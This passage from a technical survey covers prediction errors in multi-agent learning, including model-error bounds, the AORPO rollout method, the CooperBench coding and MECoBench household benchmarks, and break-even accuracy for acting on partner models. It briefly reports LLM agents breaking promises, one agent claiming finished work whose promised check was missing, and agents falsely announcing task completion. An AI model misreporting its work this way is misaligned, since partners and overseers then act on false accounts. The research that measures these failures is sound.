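1. A's real return is at least its predicted return minus C.
2. A's predicted return is at least as high as B's, because the agent chose A.
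3. B's predicted return is at least its real return minus C.

Together, these two errors can put A's real return at most 2C below B's. If C is 3 points and both plans have a predicted return of 50, A may really return 47 and B 53. When the agent already knows its current plan's real return from experience, only the prediction for the new plan can be wrong, so the new plan is sure to be better if its predicted return is more than C above the known return.

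In the doorway example, the robot that put its partner's chance of waiting at 0.9 instead of 0.5 overestimated going by 12 points (7 against −5) and underestimated waiting by 4 (1 against 5). C is therefore 12, which allows a loss of up to 24. Adding the two errors gives a closer limit of 16, and the real loss was 10. If the robot had overestimated both actions by 12 points, it would have lost nothing, because it would still have ranked waiting above going. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can also fit the average next observation well and still put the candidate actions in the wrong order.

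Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value also tends to select for overestimates. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, and searching through more plans makes it more likely that an overrated one ranks first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. In a team, it would favour plans that work only if a partner does something convenient that the partner won't do.

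### Errors that pass from one agent's model to another's

In *Models as Agents*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied a second way errors spread. In the systems they examined, each agent has a local model that predicts that agent's next observation. A learned weighting then combines all the agents' predictions into the input for the next simulated step. If agent 1's model predicts the wrong position for an enemy, that error can enter the input to agent 2's model one step later.

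Their bound is

|J − Ĵ| ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × [ 2ε_π + (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ εₜ ].

Here J and Ĵ are the total discounted returns in the real environment and in the models, R_max is the largest reward, and ε_π is the change in the joint policy since the last round of data collection. The last term adds up εₜ, the combined error of the local models at simulated step t, over all steps. Each εₜ is an average over the observations the models have produced by step t, so earlier errors affect it.

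Zhang and colleagues use the largest error for every step, while this bound keeps each step's error separate. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, total returns can differ by at most 10 R_max. Suppose the error is 0.02 at every step except the fifth, where it is 0.2. Using the largest error throughout makes the model part of the bound 18 R_max, which is useless because it exceeds that maximum. With separate errors, it is about 2.9 R_max. But this bound has no term for partner models, because the rollouts use the partners' actual policies. It covers how errors about the world spread between agents, but not the further error that arises when an agent must also predict its partners' decisions.

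Wu and colleagues drew a training method from it. The method simulates four or five candidate predictions six to ten steps ahead and keeps the one with the lowest estimated total error, rather than accepting each local model's best guess for the next step. They tested it on eight maps of a StarCraft II benchmark, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. With little training data, it won more often than MAMBA, the multi-agent system it extends. On the one map where they examined the errors, its predictions were slightly worse than MAMBA's over the first two steps but accumulated much less error after that. This is consistent with accurate single steps and accurate long forecasts being partly different goals, though a trained network estimated the errors.

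Adding up the errors for each partner can also miss correlation between partners, because Zhang and colleagues' sum assumes that partners choose independently in a given state. Suppose two partners each go left half the time but always go to the same side. A model that gives each a 50% chance of going left is exactly right about each partner, but if it treats them as independent, it expects them to split up half the time, which they never do. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove more generally that when a model predicts each agent's next state separately, the team's error is at most the sum of the individual errors plus a term for correlation between the agents. When every individual prediction is perfect, the team's error equals the correlation term, which is 0.5 in this example.

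### How loose the bounds are

A bound must hold in the worst case, so it adds up errors that in practice often cancel or do no harm. Shmueli and Shperberg derived a bound and also measured the gap it limits, so they could check how much this matters. Their agents learn mostly inside a simulation of the whole team, and the quantity of interest is a cost, such as units lost in a StarCraft battle or time a simulated robot spends above a speed limit. For rollouts of 14 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap if the average error in predicting the team's next state is above 0.16, and the data weren't enough to establish that the error was below that level.

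The measured gap was much smaller than the worst case but still serious. The simulation underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in both main settings. A plan based on it would have looked considerably safer than it was. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore set the penalty for cost from real episodes and used the simulation only to improve the agents' policies.

The bounds also leave out how partners adapt during a rollout. Zhang and colleagues' δ covers changes in the partners' policies since the data were collected, but within a rollout each partner follows a fixed rule from states to actions. This rule can't describe a partner that revises its view of the agent after an unexpected move, unless the state includes what the partner has seen. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026), a proposal without experiments, makes this objection for human partners, whom it describes as adaptive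 and only partly observed. It suggests representing the partner separately in the agent's world model, so that the agent can infer what the partner is like from its behaviour.

### Trusting each partner model for a different number of steps

Even a loose bound can show where the error comes from. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, a poor model of one partner costs more with every simulated step, and shortening the whole rollout would waste the good models of the others. Their method, Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollout Policy Optimization (AORPO), gives each partner model its own limit. In a rollout of k steps, the agent uses its model of partner j for the first

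nⱼ = k × (smallest error of any partner model) / εⱼ

steps, rounded down. For the remaining steps, it sends the simulated state to the real partner and asks what it would do there. The table shows the result for three partners with errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 and k = 10. The last two columns give each partner's contribution to the bracket in the bound.

| Error of partner model | Steps predicted | Steps asked | Contribution if always predicted | Contribution with AORPO |
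|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 4.40 | 1.90 |

The rule more than halves the total and makes the three contributions similar. It doesn't produce a guarantee, because the bound is uninformative once the bracket reaches 1. The rule also compares the partner models only with one another, so three models with errors of 0.5 would each be trusted for all ten steps, just like three with errors of 0.05. The experiments reduce this danger by starting with k = 1 and raising it during training to between 5 and 10, depending on the task. With k = 1, the agent asks every partner whose model is less accurate than the best one. The working algorithm also uses each model's average error on recent held-out data, whereas the theorem requires the error in the worst state, which an agent can't normally measure.

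Zhang and colleagues tested AORPO on three small cooperative tasks with episodes of 25 steps. In one, a speaker that can't move has to guide a listener to the right landmark. In another, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. In the third, a leader knows which landmark belongs to which agent and has to tell the other two. On the first two tasks, AORPO matched the final performance of methods that learn without a model, and needed fewer steps in the real environment. On the third, it matched their final performance with fewer exchanges between the agents, even though it sends questions to partners during its rollouts, because it learned faster.

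A comparison on the task with three landmarks isolates the effect of AORPO's adaptive rule. Rollouts that always used the partner models drifted furthest from the real course of events, and performance suffered. Rollouts that always asked the real partners needed more exchanges than AORPO to reach the same performance.

In theory, an agent should ask its partners first and predict later, because errors that enter late have less time to grow. On the speaker-and-listener task, asking first did reduce drift in rollouts of more than 15 steps. Yet agents learned more efficiently when they predicted first, with both k = 10 and k = 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated state is already unrealistic by the end of a rollout. A partner model produces nonsense there, while a real partner's answer still teaches the agent how that partner behaves. They say this needs further study.

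AORPO needs partners that can answer hypothetical questions at any time during training, which people and unreachable partners can't do. Shmueli and Shperberg give some idea of how losing a communication channel can affect performance during execution. Their agents normally exchange messages about their last actions and their summaries of the situation. When agents trained with messages had to act without them, average reward on a two-legged robot task fell from 2,527 to 982, and average cost rose from 17 to 64. However, results varied enormously between the three runs, and the loss was small or absent on two tasks with a four-legged robot.

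### Short forecasts and frequent replanning

An agent can also limit how much errors compound by looking only a few steps ahead and then replanning from what it observes. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a multi-agent forecast becomes less useful. Its planner generates eight candidate sequences of joint actions, simulates each one, and carries out the first joint action of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans again.

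They compared predicted with real returns in 29 combinations of task and training data, using 2,000 recorded stretches of play for each. At eight steps, the correlation between the predicted and the real ranking averaged 0.81. At 16 steps it fell to 0.65, and the loss from choosing by prediction rose from 0.13 to 0.22 on a normalised scale. They therefore capped forecasts at eight steps. With this cap, planning beat acting directly on the same policy in 26 of 30 settings, with an average relative gain of 22%. A forecast can thus be wrong in detail but good enough for choosing between plans, provided that the agent doesn't follow the chosen plan for long.

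Better models can remain useful over longer rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), a single-agent study, makes long rollouts workable by combining 100 separately trained models and normalising the signals inside each network. An influential earlier method combined only five models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

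Zou and colleagues' planner sees what every agent sees and chooses all their actions, so the measured decay comes entirely from errors in predicting the environment. Most agents in a team control only their own actions and must also predict their partners' choices, so their forecasts will probably stop being useful sooner.

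## What wrong expectations do in software and household tasks

Bounds on an agent's return limit the harm mispredictions can do in the worst case, but they don't show how much harm occurs in ordinary work. Two benchmarks published in 2026 give some idea. In one, pairs of LLM agents add features to the same software, and in the other, teams of agents do chores in a simulated home. Agents in both can message each other about their plans, but they often act as if their partners had said nothing.

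### Two agents working on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and must each add a different feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. They are compatible, since the researchers wrote joint solutions that pass the tests for all of them, but they overlap enough that the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

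Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, which its partner can't open. It can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages, which appear in the partner's next prompt. To write code that will fit, it has to predict what its partner's code will look like. It can't find out whether it was right until both have finished, when the benchmark combines their work in up to three ways:

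1. Git, the standard version-control program, merges the two sets of changes. It can combine edits to different lines but reports a conflict if both agents changed the same lines.
2. If that doesn't produce working code, a second merge keeps both versions wherever they conflict.
3. If that fails too, a small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation.

The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues had a single agent add both features, so it had no partner to predict and nothing to merge. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks each model completed.

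| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Adding up the rows gives an average loss of 46%. The paper's own estimates are lower, at 30% in its abstract and 41% in an analysis that weights difficulty levels more evenly. The loss was greatest on medium-difficulty tasks.

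In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were probably easier than most, because the two-agent figure is more than twice what GPT-5 pairs achieved on the full set. If each agent had the same independent chance of spoiling the result, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. If each pair of agents had the same independent chance instead, it would have fallen to 32% and 10%, since three agents form three pairs and four agents form six. The measured decline lies between these two predictions, which fits a mixture of mistakes agents make on their own and mistakes that arise between partners, though 46 tasks are too few to establish this.

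Letting agents chat did not significantly change any model's success rate, and GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without it. Messages did reduce conflicts. With Git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with chat and 13.9% without it, but the other two merging steps made up the difference by recovering more work from the pairs that couldn't chat. Agents used up to 20% of their actions on messages, and much of the benefit was avoiding conflicts that software could resolve afterwards. A project with stricter merging would probably gain more from chat.

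No merging method could fix code written under different assumptions. In one run, an agent told its partner that it had renamed a function from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it accept several files. The partner replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", which was its own copy with the old function, and wrote code for a single file name. The merged program passed a list of files to that code, which treated the list as one name and looked for a file that didn't exist.

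### Knowing the partner's plan and not using it

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other worked as if it weren't doing it.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the two never set up an agreement that they could check.
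- **Poor communication (26%).** An agent left a question unanswered, for example, or didn't explain its intentions.

One example of a wrong expectation comes from Outlines, a library that includes prompt templates. Agent B has to add a shared list of filters that any template can use, while agent A is changing how the same file handles templates.

1. A announces that it will remove two methods and write a new function, which will call B's `get_global_filters`.
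2. B announces that it will insert a block of code containing the shared list, and says exactly where.
3. A then works as if B's block won't exist, apparently adding a filter list of its own.
4. The merge fails.

A's stated prediction was correct and even named the function that B would supply, but A then wrote code that didn't follow from it. The 42% therefore includes failures to use a correct prediction, which a more accurate partner model wouldn't prevent. Models often made a similar mistake in Rocca and colleagues' word game.

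Some of the broken commitments, by contrast, led to mispredictions in the strict sense. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later reported that its work was complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had expected the check as promised and had built on that expectation, so the misprediction began with the agent that made the promise.

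Even a correct prediction and a clear warning may not help. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns of a merge conflict if its partner also adds a certain heading and data type, and the partner replies that it will add the complete section, including both. The partner's version of the data type contained an error and survived the merge, so the first agent's feature failed its tests. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, found that the agents' fluency in English often hid failures, though he had expected it to help them coordinate more closely.

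The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The 95% interval for wrong expectations runs from about 29% to 56%, and for broken commitments from about 21% to 46%, so either could be the more common cause. The result also depends on how the failures are classified. When GPT-5 labelled the visible symptoms in all failed runs, duplicated work made up 33.2% and incompatible designs 29.7%, while broken commitments and claims that the partner couldn't verify came to only 8% together. Humans agreed with GPT-5's labels in 48 of 50 cases, but this checks only the symptoms, not their causes. GPT-5 also had to count a failure as a coding error unless the conversation contained evidence of poor coordination, so it probably missed mispredictions that neither agent put into words.

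All five models date from 2025 and ran in one agent framework, OpenHands. The prompt, already revised several times to prevent such failures, included an instruction for agents to agree on exact line numbers.

### Whether to verify or trust

Khatua and colleagues suggest that model training contributes to these failures. Models learn to look for evidence and to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But suppose a partner reports adding a function at line 50. A cautious agent looks at line 50 in its own copy, which has no such function. If it goes by what it can see, it will plan as if its partner had done nothing. Khatua and colleagues call this the *trust paradox*, because agents trained to verify claims must cooperate in a setting where they have to take their partners' claims on trust.

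The explanation fits the run with the renamed function, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. Making agents believe everything their partners say would prevent some of the wrong expectations, but it would also leave them more exposed to broken commitments, which were nearly as common in the sample.

Successful pairs sometimes worked around the problem by being specific. In one run, an agent said it would change lines 68–84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert code after line 84. Neither had to see the other's work to know where it was safe to edit. In another run, an agent noticed that the two plans might overlap and offered two complete ways of dividing the work, so its partner only had to pick one. Such exchanges were rare, even though the prompt included an instruction to divide shared files into separate line ranges.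 Tools that check commitments between coding agents are meant to make these exchanges routine.

### Human pairs and newer models

The difficulty of dividing closely related work can't be the main reason pairs of agents do worse. In a later version of the paper, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved about 9 in 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, compared with about 3 in 10 for agents. Lack of coding skill isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the best models still failed about half of the tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone. The human result doesn't show that people predict each other better, since they may communicate better, keep more of their promises or write code that is easier to combine.

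Newer models have reduced the loss in some conditions but not in others. The CooperBench website (2026) reports a May run with GPT-5.5 in which agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's code. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. Both studies also tried more organised teams. In the CooperBench run, one agent led and combined the work, and both agents shared a task list and notes. In *Relic*, agents propose working rules, and software enforces the ones they adopt.

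| Model and set-up | Tasks | One agent | Ordinary pair | Organised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | about 650 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent | about 50 | 56% | 42% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half as often in an ordinary pair as it did alone, a drop similar to that of the leading models of 2025. With GPT-5.5, the loss was 5 points in one agent framework and 14 in another, so the software around the model matters a good deal. The advantage of organised teams over a single agent is less certain than it appears in the table. Relic's advantage is two tasks out of 47, and CooperBench's follow-up on 50 pairs found the team ahead by only 2 points, which is within the noise. On the full set, the team was also slower, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent.

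Access to the partner's code should have eased the conflict between verifying and trusting, but in 32% of the ordinary GPT-5.5 pairs, the agents fetched each other's work and submitted identical changes. CooperBench describes this as a failure in which the pair ends up with one feature and loses the other. That description must be incomplete, because only 13% of pairs merged cleanly but 51% passed. Many pairs with conflicts or identical changes must therefore have passed, presumably because one agent had already combined both features.

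Some of the 652 tasks may also be impossible, and Du and colleagues excluded 183 as broken. If no agent could have passed those, GPT-5's original scores would rise to 67% alone and 39% in pairs, but its relative loss from working in pairs would still be 42%.

All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which did well with unfamiliar partners in *Overcooked*, so the loss may well be smaller with current models.

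### Reaching for the same object

Coding agents may work for a long time before a wrong expectation has any visible effect, while household agents can discover one in the next step. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simulator where agents see the rooms through a camera and must put two to seven objects in the right places, such as plates in a dishwasher. Each of the 96 tasks has two versions. In the parallel version, every agent can go anywhere. In the sequential version, each agent is limited to its own rooms, so agents have to hand objects to one another. Before each action, every agent can send one message to all the others.

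A second agent helped most models in the parallel tasks, even though the team had the same total number of steps as a single agent. With Qwen3-VL-32B, however, adding more agents didn't keep improving the results.

| Agents | Steps per agent | Success with messages | Success without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 30 | 80.2% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 84.4% | 46.9% |
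| 5 | 12 | 74.0% | not tested |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at five agents partly to *duplicate grabs*, where several agents reach for the same object at once. The simulator gives the object to one of them at random, and the others waste a step. With five agents, 57.4% of runs included a duplicate grab. In teams of two, the highest rate for any model was 21.9%, for InternVL3.5-241B, which also did worse in a pair than alone. Duplicate grabs can't explain the whole decline, because each agent in a team of five has only 12 steps to find, fetch and deliver its objects.

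In one run, agent 1 says that it has found the wine on the coffee table and will grab it, and agent 4 says that it is grabbing the same wine. Both messages arrive before either agent acts, yet both agents reach for the bottle as if the other will give way, much like the two robots at the doorway that both decide to go. The agents are copies of one model, so this may be another case of the symmetry trap.

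Messages nevertheless helped far more here than in CooperBench. Without them, the success rate of two Gemma 4 31B agents fell from 83.3% to 71.9% in parallel tasks and from 82.3% to 17.7% in sequential ones, where both agents must be at the same door to hand over an object. One likely reason is that household agents send messages about their next action and see the result at once, while coding agents have to use messages to predict code they won't see until the work is over.

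As in the coding tasks, specific messages were associated with better results. Runs in which an agent asked a partner for a concrete action, such as fetching a second apple from the kitchen, had success rates 12 to 13 points higher than other runs. When agents divided the work more broadly, such as when one offered to handle the kitchen, success rates were 2 points higher in parallel tasks and about 12 points lower in sequential ones. These are correlations, and agents may divide the work differently when a task is harder.

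### False beliefs that partners pass on

In a duplicate grab, an agent mispredicts what its partner will do. Liu and colleagues also found failures in which an agent was wrong about the state of the home and convinced its partners. In one run, an agent wrongly announced that all the items were on the bathroom counter and the task was complete, and every agent then waited until time ran out.

In another run, agent 3 mistakes a bowl for a wineglass, says that it has found the wineglass, and puts the bowl on the kitchen table. Two partners conclude that agent 3 is dealing with the wineglass and turn to the plate and the water glass. Nobody looks for the real wineglass again. The partners had predicted agent 3's movements well enough, and even a perfect model of its behaviour would have predicted only that it was about to carry something to the table. They needed to know what the object was,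 and they could have found out by looking at it.

The broken promise in CooperBench involves both kinds of error. Before the promised check was due, the partner mispredicted what the other agent would write. Once that agent had reported its work complete, the partner also had a false belief about the existing code.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents falsely announced completion in 1.0% of parallel runs and 1.5% of sequential runs, or roughly 20 runs of each kind. All of these runs failed, while 73.7% of the other parallel runs and 40.9% of the other sequential runs succeeded. This is partly true by definition, because a team that stops before the task is done has failed. But the partners didn't have to accept the announcement, since each agent's prompt includes the current progress of the task.

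These announcements were so rare that they could have lowered average success in parallel tasks by only about 0.7 points. Duplicate grabs occurred in 22.9% of parallel runs, and success was 9 points lower in those runs than in the rest. If the grabs caused the whole difference, they lowered average success by about 2 points, nearly three times as much as the announcements could have. Their effect may have been smaller, since duplicate grabs are also more common in large teams and with models that cooperate poorly in other ways.

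## How accurate predictions must be before acting on them helps

An agent can ignore its predictions and fall back on a default, such as waiting at the doorway or leaving its partners to choose their own tasks. Acting on predictions helps only if it works better than that default on average. Beaumaster and Schrater worked out how accurate the predictions must be for this. They also found that accuracy alone often doesn't determine whether acting on predictions helps, because it also depends on how much harm each error does and whether several agents make the same error at once.

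### Break-even accuracy

Count a team's result as zero when it ignores its predictions. Suppose that acting on a correct belief about a partner adds 1 to the result, and acting on a wrong one changes it by ℓ. If the belief is correct with probability a, acting on it changes the result on average by

a + (1 − a) × ℓ.

If ℓ is negative, this average is zero when a × (1 + |ℓ|) = |ℓ|. The break-even accuracy is therefore

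a* = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|).

If acting on a wrong belief loses twice as much as acting on a correct one gains, the threshold is 2/3, because two correct beliefs make up for each wrong one. The threshold is 1/3 if the loss is half the gain, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain. The doorway's threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a loss of three times the gain. If ℓ is zero or positive, there is no threshold, because acting on a wrong belief is no worse than ignoring it.

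In the formula, the required accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the prediction is to make. A partner's next step may be easier to predict than its plan for the next hour, but both predictions need the same accuracy if the harm from a wrong prediction, relative to the benefit of a correct one, is the same for both.

Beaumaster and Schrater measured the accuracy threshold in three tasks. They started with true beliefs about each partner, made a chosen share of those beliefs false, and compared the team's result with that of a team that ignored its beliefs.

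In *task assignment*, twelve workers each follow one of ten hidden rules. Workers left alone pick tasks that suit their rules and get decent but not optimal results. Each round, a coordinator assigns one worker to a task based on its belief about that worker's rule. Giving a worker the wrong type of task only wastes the round at the lowest penalty setting, but at the highest the worker also drops out for several rounds.

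In *Level-Based Foraging*, six agents collect food on a grid, and a group can lift a piece only if its members' combined level is high enough. A coordinator forms groups based on its estimates of the agents' levels, and the team receives a penalty when a lift fails.

In the card game *Hanabi*, players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. In this version, each of the four players follows one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a colour hint means "play the newest of these cards" and a rank hint means "keep these cards". Convention B swaps the meanings. The player giving a hint has to use the receiver's convention, so a wrong belief about it can lead the receiver to play the wrong card and lose one of the team's lives. A team that loses all its lives scores zero. Teams that gave only hints that were safe under both conventions scored 11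 to 13 points out of 25, while teams with correct beliefs about their partners' conventions scored 18 to 20.

| Task | Cost of an error, lowest to highest | Break-even accuracy, lowest to highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | A wasted round to several lost rounds | 0.655 to 0.779 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Penalty of 0 to 1 for a failed lift | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Hanabi | Five lives to one | 0.62 to 0.85 |

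In task assignment, the formula gives thresholds within 0.01 of the measured ones. It implies that a wrong belief there does 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good at the lowest setting, and 3.5 times as much at the highest. In Level-Based Foraging without a penalty, the coordinator can be wrong about nearly two thirds of the levels and still do better by acting on its beliefs than by ignoring them.

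The threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. When Beaumaster and Schrater changed task assignment so that workers did nothing unless the coordinator assigned them a task, the threshold disappeared because a wrong assignment no longer interrupted useful work.

### Cheap errors and costly ones

A single accuracy figure combines errors that do little harm with errors that do a lot. In Level-Based Foraging, a coordinator that underestimates agents' levels sends too many agents to each piece of food. This wastes effort but never causes a lift to fail, so the break-even accuracy for underestimates was 0.697 whatever the penalty for failed lifts. Overestimates had no break-even accuracy at low penalties, but they became the more dangerous error once the penalty exceeded about 1.3.

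Task assignment showed the same contrast. If the coordinator mistook a worker's rule for another that suits the same type of task, the threshold was 0.261 at every cost setting. If it mistook the rule for one that suits a different type, the threshold rose from 0.693 to 0.819 across those settings.

Seven trained classifiers did well in task assignment despite poor accuracy, mainly because fewer than 0.4% of their errors confused types of task. They identified only 42% to 53% of the workers' rules, which is below the general threshold at every cost tested, so an accuracy cutoff would have rejected them all. But acting on their predictions beat ignoring them in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and cost.

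### When errors coincide

The break-even formula treats each belief separately, but a plan often depends on several beliefs, and it matters whether they tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose there are two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. If their errors always occur together, both are wrong 20% of the time and both are right the other 80%.

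| What the plan needs | Failure with independent errors | Failure with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct belief | 4% | 20% |
| Two correct beliefs | 36% | 20% |

Each belief is 80% accurate in all four cases. Sharing a belief makes failure five times as likely when one agent could have covered for another's mistake. But it helps when any single mistake is enough to cause failure, because agents that share a belief make their mistakes together, and so on fewer occasions.

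Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this. Suppose two teams have equally accurate beliefs, but one team's errors are independent and the other's tend to occur together. On average, the team whose errors occur together does no better than the other if a further error does more harm when other beliefs are already wrong, and no worse if it does less harm in that case.

There is also a proof that no rule based on accuracy can be right for every partner model once errors interact. Suppose acting on a partner model helps if all its beliefs are right and hurts if all are wrong, and some group of wrong beliefs does more or less harm together than the sum of the harms each would do alone. Then there are two partner models that are equally accurate about every belief, but acting on one helps the team and acting on the other hurts it.

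In Hanabi, the team can usually save a player's important cards if any one of the three observers has the right belief about that player's convention. With five lives and beliefs that were 70% accurate, acting on the beliefs brought 26% of the possible improvement when errors were independent. When all observers held the same belief about each player, the team did worse than if it had ignored its beliefs, by 9% of the possible improvement. The accuracy above which acting on beliefs helped was 62% when errors were independent and 73% when observers held the same beliefs.

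Beaumaster and Schrater found that shared errors made almost no difference when players had only one life. They had predicted a net gain, because a single misreading can end such a game, so it should help if the misreadings coincide. Apparently, observers who shared errors were less able to cover for each other, and this cancelled the gain.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Identical agents can collide because they predict each other in the same way, and identical observers can make the same mistake about a partner. To measure such shared mistakes, Beaumaster and Schrater gave five language models the public record of the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games, along with a description of both conventions. Each model judged which convention each player was using, and separate answers from the same model represented that player's three observers.

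The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the record held no evidence about the others. The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as the model, who would all be wrong at once just as often.

| Observers | Accuracy of one | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Worth in independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
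| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

A single observer was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and just over 11% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. The better models had mostly stopped making the errors that varied from one answer to the next. When one GPT-5.4-mini answer misread a player, the other three answers did too in 41% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5.

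Most of this overlap arises because some players are harder than others for any model to read. The rest is specific to each model and was largest for Opus 5.5. More reasoning didn't help. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about hinted players, and its three copies were worth 1.10 observers instead of 1.11.

Mixing models helped somewhat. Teams of different Claude models were less accurate on average than teams of Opus 5.5 copies, but all three observers were wrong at the same time less often. For players who hadn't received a hint, every model mostly answered "A", the convention that the prompt listed first, so the observers tended to give the same answer even when they had no evidence to misread.

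Extra copies of a model add little in other kinds of task too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so mixing models should help, but far less than if their errors were independent. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 vision-language models from eight families were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

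People also share errors. Using data from a forecasting tournament, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Forecasters with the same training showed no such increase. This suggests that sharing information may align errors more than sharing a method does, although people may not have joined teams at random.

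With the language models, the accuracy threshold was wrong in both directions. Five Hanabi teams met it but then did worse than a team that ignored its beliefs, though two were only marginally worse. In task assignment, five uses of a model fell below the threshold but still helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified only about half of the workers' rules, but acting on its beliefs achieved 22% of the possible improvement even at the highest cost.

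### Testing a partner model before using it

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test that accounts for costs and shared errors before a team acts on a partner model. They call it the *Blind-Spot Gate*, and it has four steps:

1. In a simulator, give the agents true beliefs, then make one belief wrong and measure how the result changes. Repeat this for each belief u to get its cost cᵤ, which is normally negative.
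2. Make beliefs u and v wrong together, and measure how far the change differs from cᵤ + cᵥ. This difference is the interaction Iᵤᵥ.
3. Compare the partner model's predictions with the truth. Count how often it is wrong about u, which gives qᵤ, and how much more often it is wrong about both u and v than it would be if errors were independent, which gives Δᵤᵥ.
4. Estimate the benefit of acting on the model, and act only if it is positive:

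B̂ = b₀ + Σᵤ qᵤcᵤ + Σᵤ﹤ᵥ (qᵤqᵥ + λΔᵤᵥ) Iᵤᵥ.

Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right, λ sets the weight of the measured overlap, and the last sum counts each pair once. In the main tests λ is 1, so the bracket is the probability that both beliefs are wrong.

Suppose the plan that needs at least one of its two beliefs to be right has a benefit of 1 if it succeeds and −9 if it fails. One error alone doesn't change the benefit, so each error's separate effect is 0. Both errors together lower the benefit by 10, so the interaction is −10. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong with probability 0.04, so B̂ = 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6 and the team should act. If the errors are shared, that probability is 0.2, so B̂ = 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 and the team shouldn't act.

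Beaumaster and Schrater compared this rule with simpler ones on 57 combinations of language-model team and cost setting. They made each decision from a random half of the games, checked it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. A *false approval* in the table is a decision to act where acting clearly hurt. *Average loss* measures how far the result fell short of the better choice between acting and not acting.

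| Decision rule | False approvals per repetition | Repetitions with any | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 3.2 | 20 of 20 | 0.056 |
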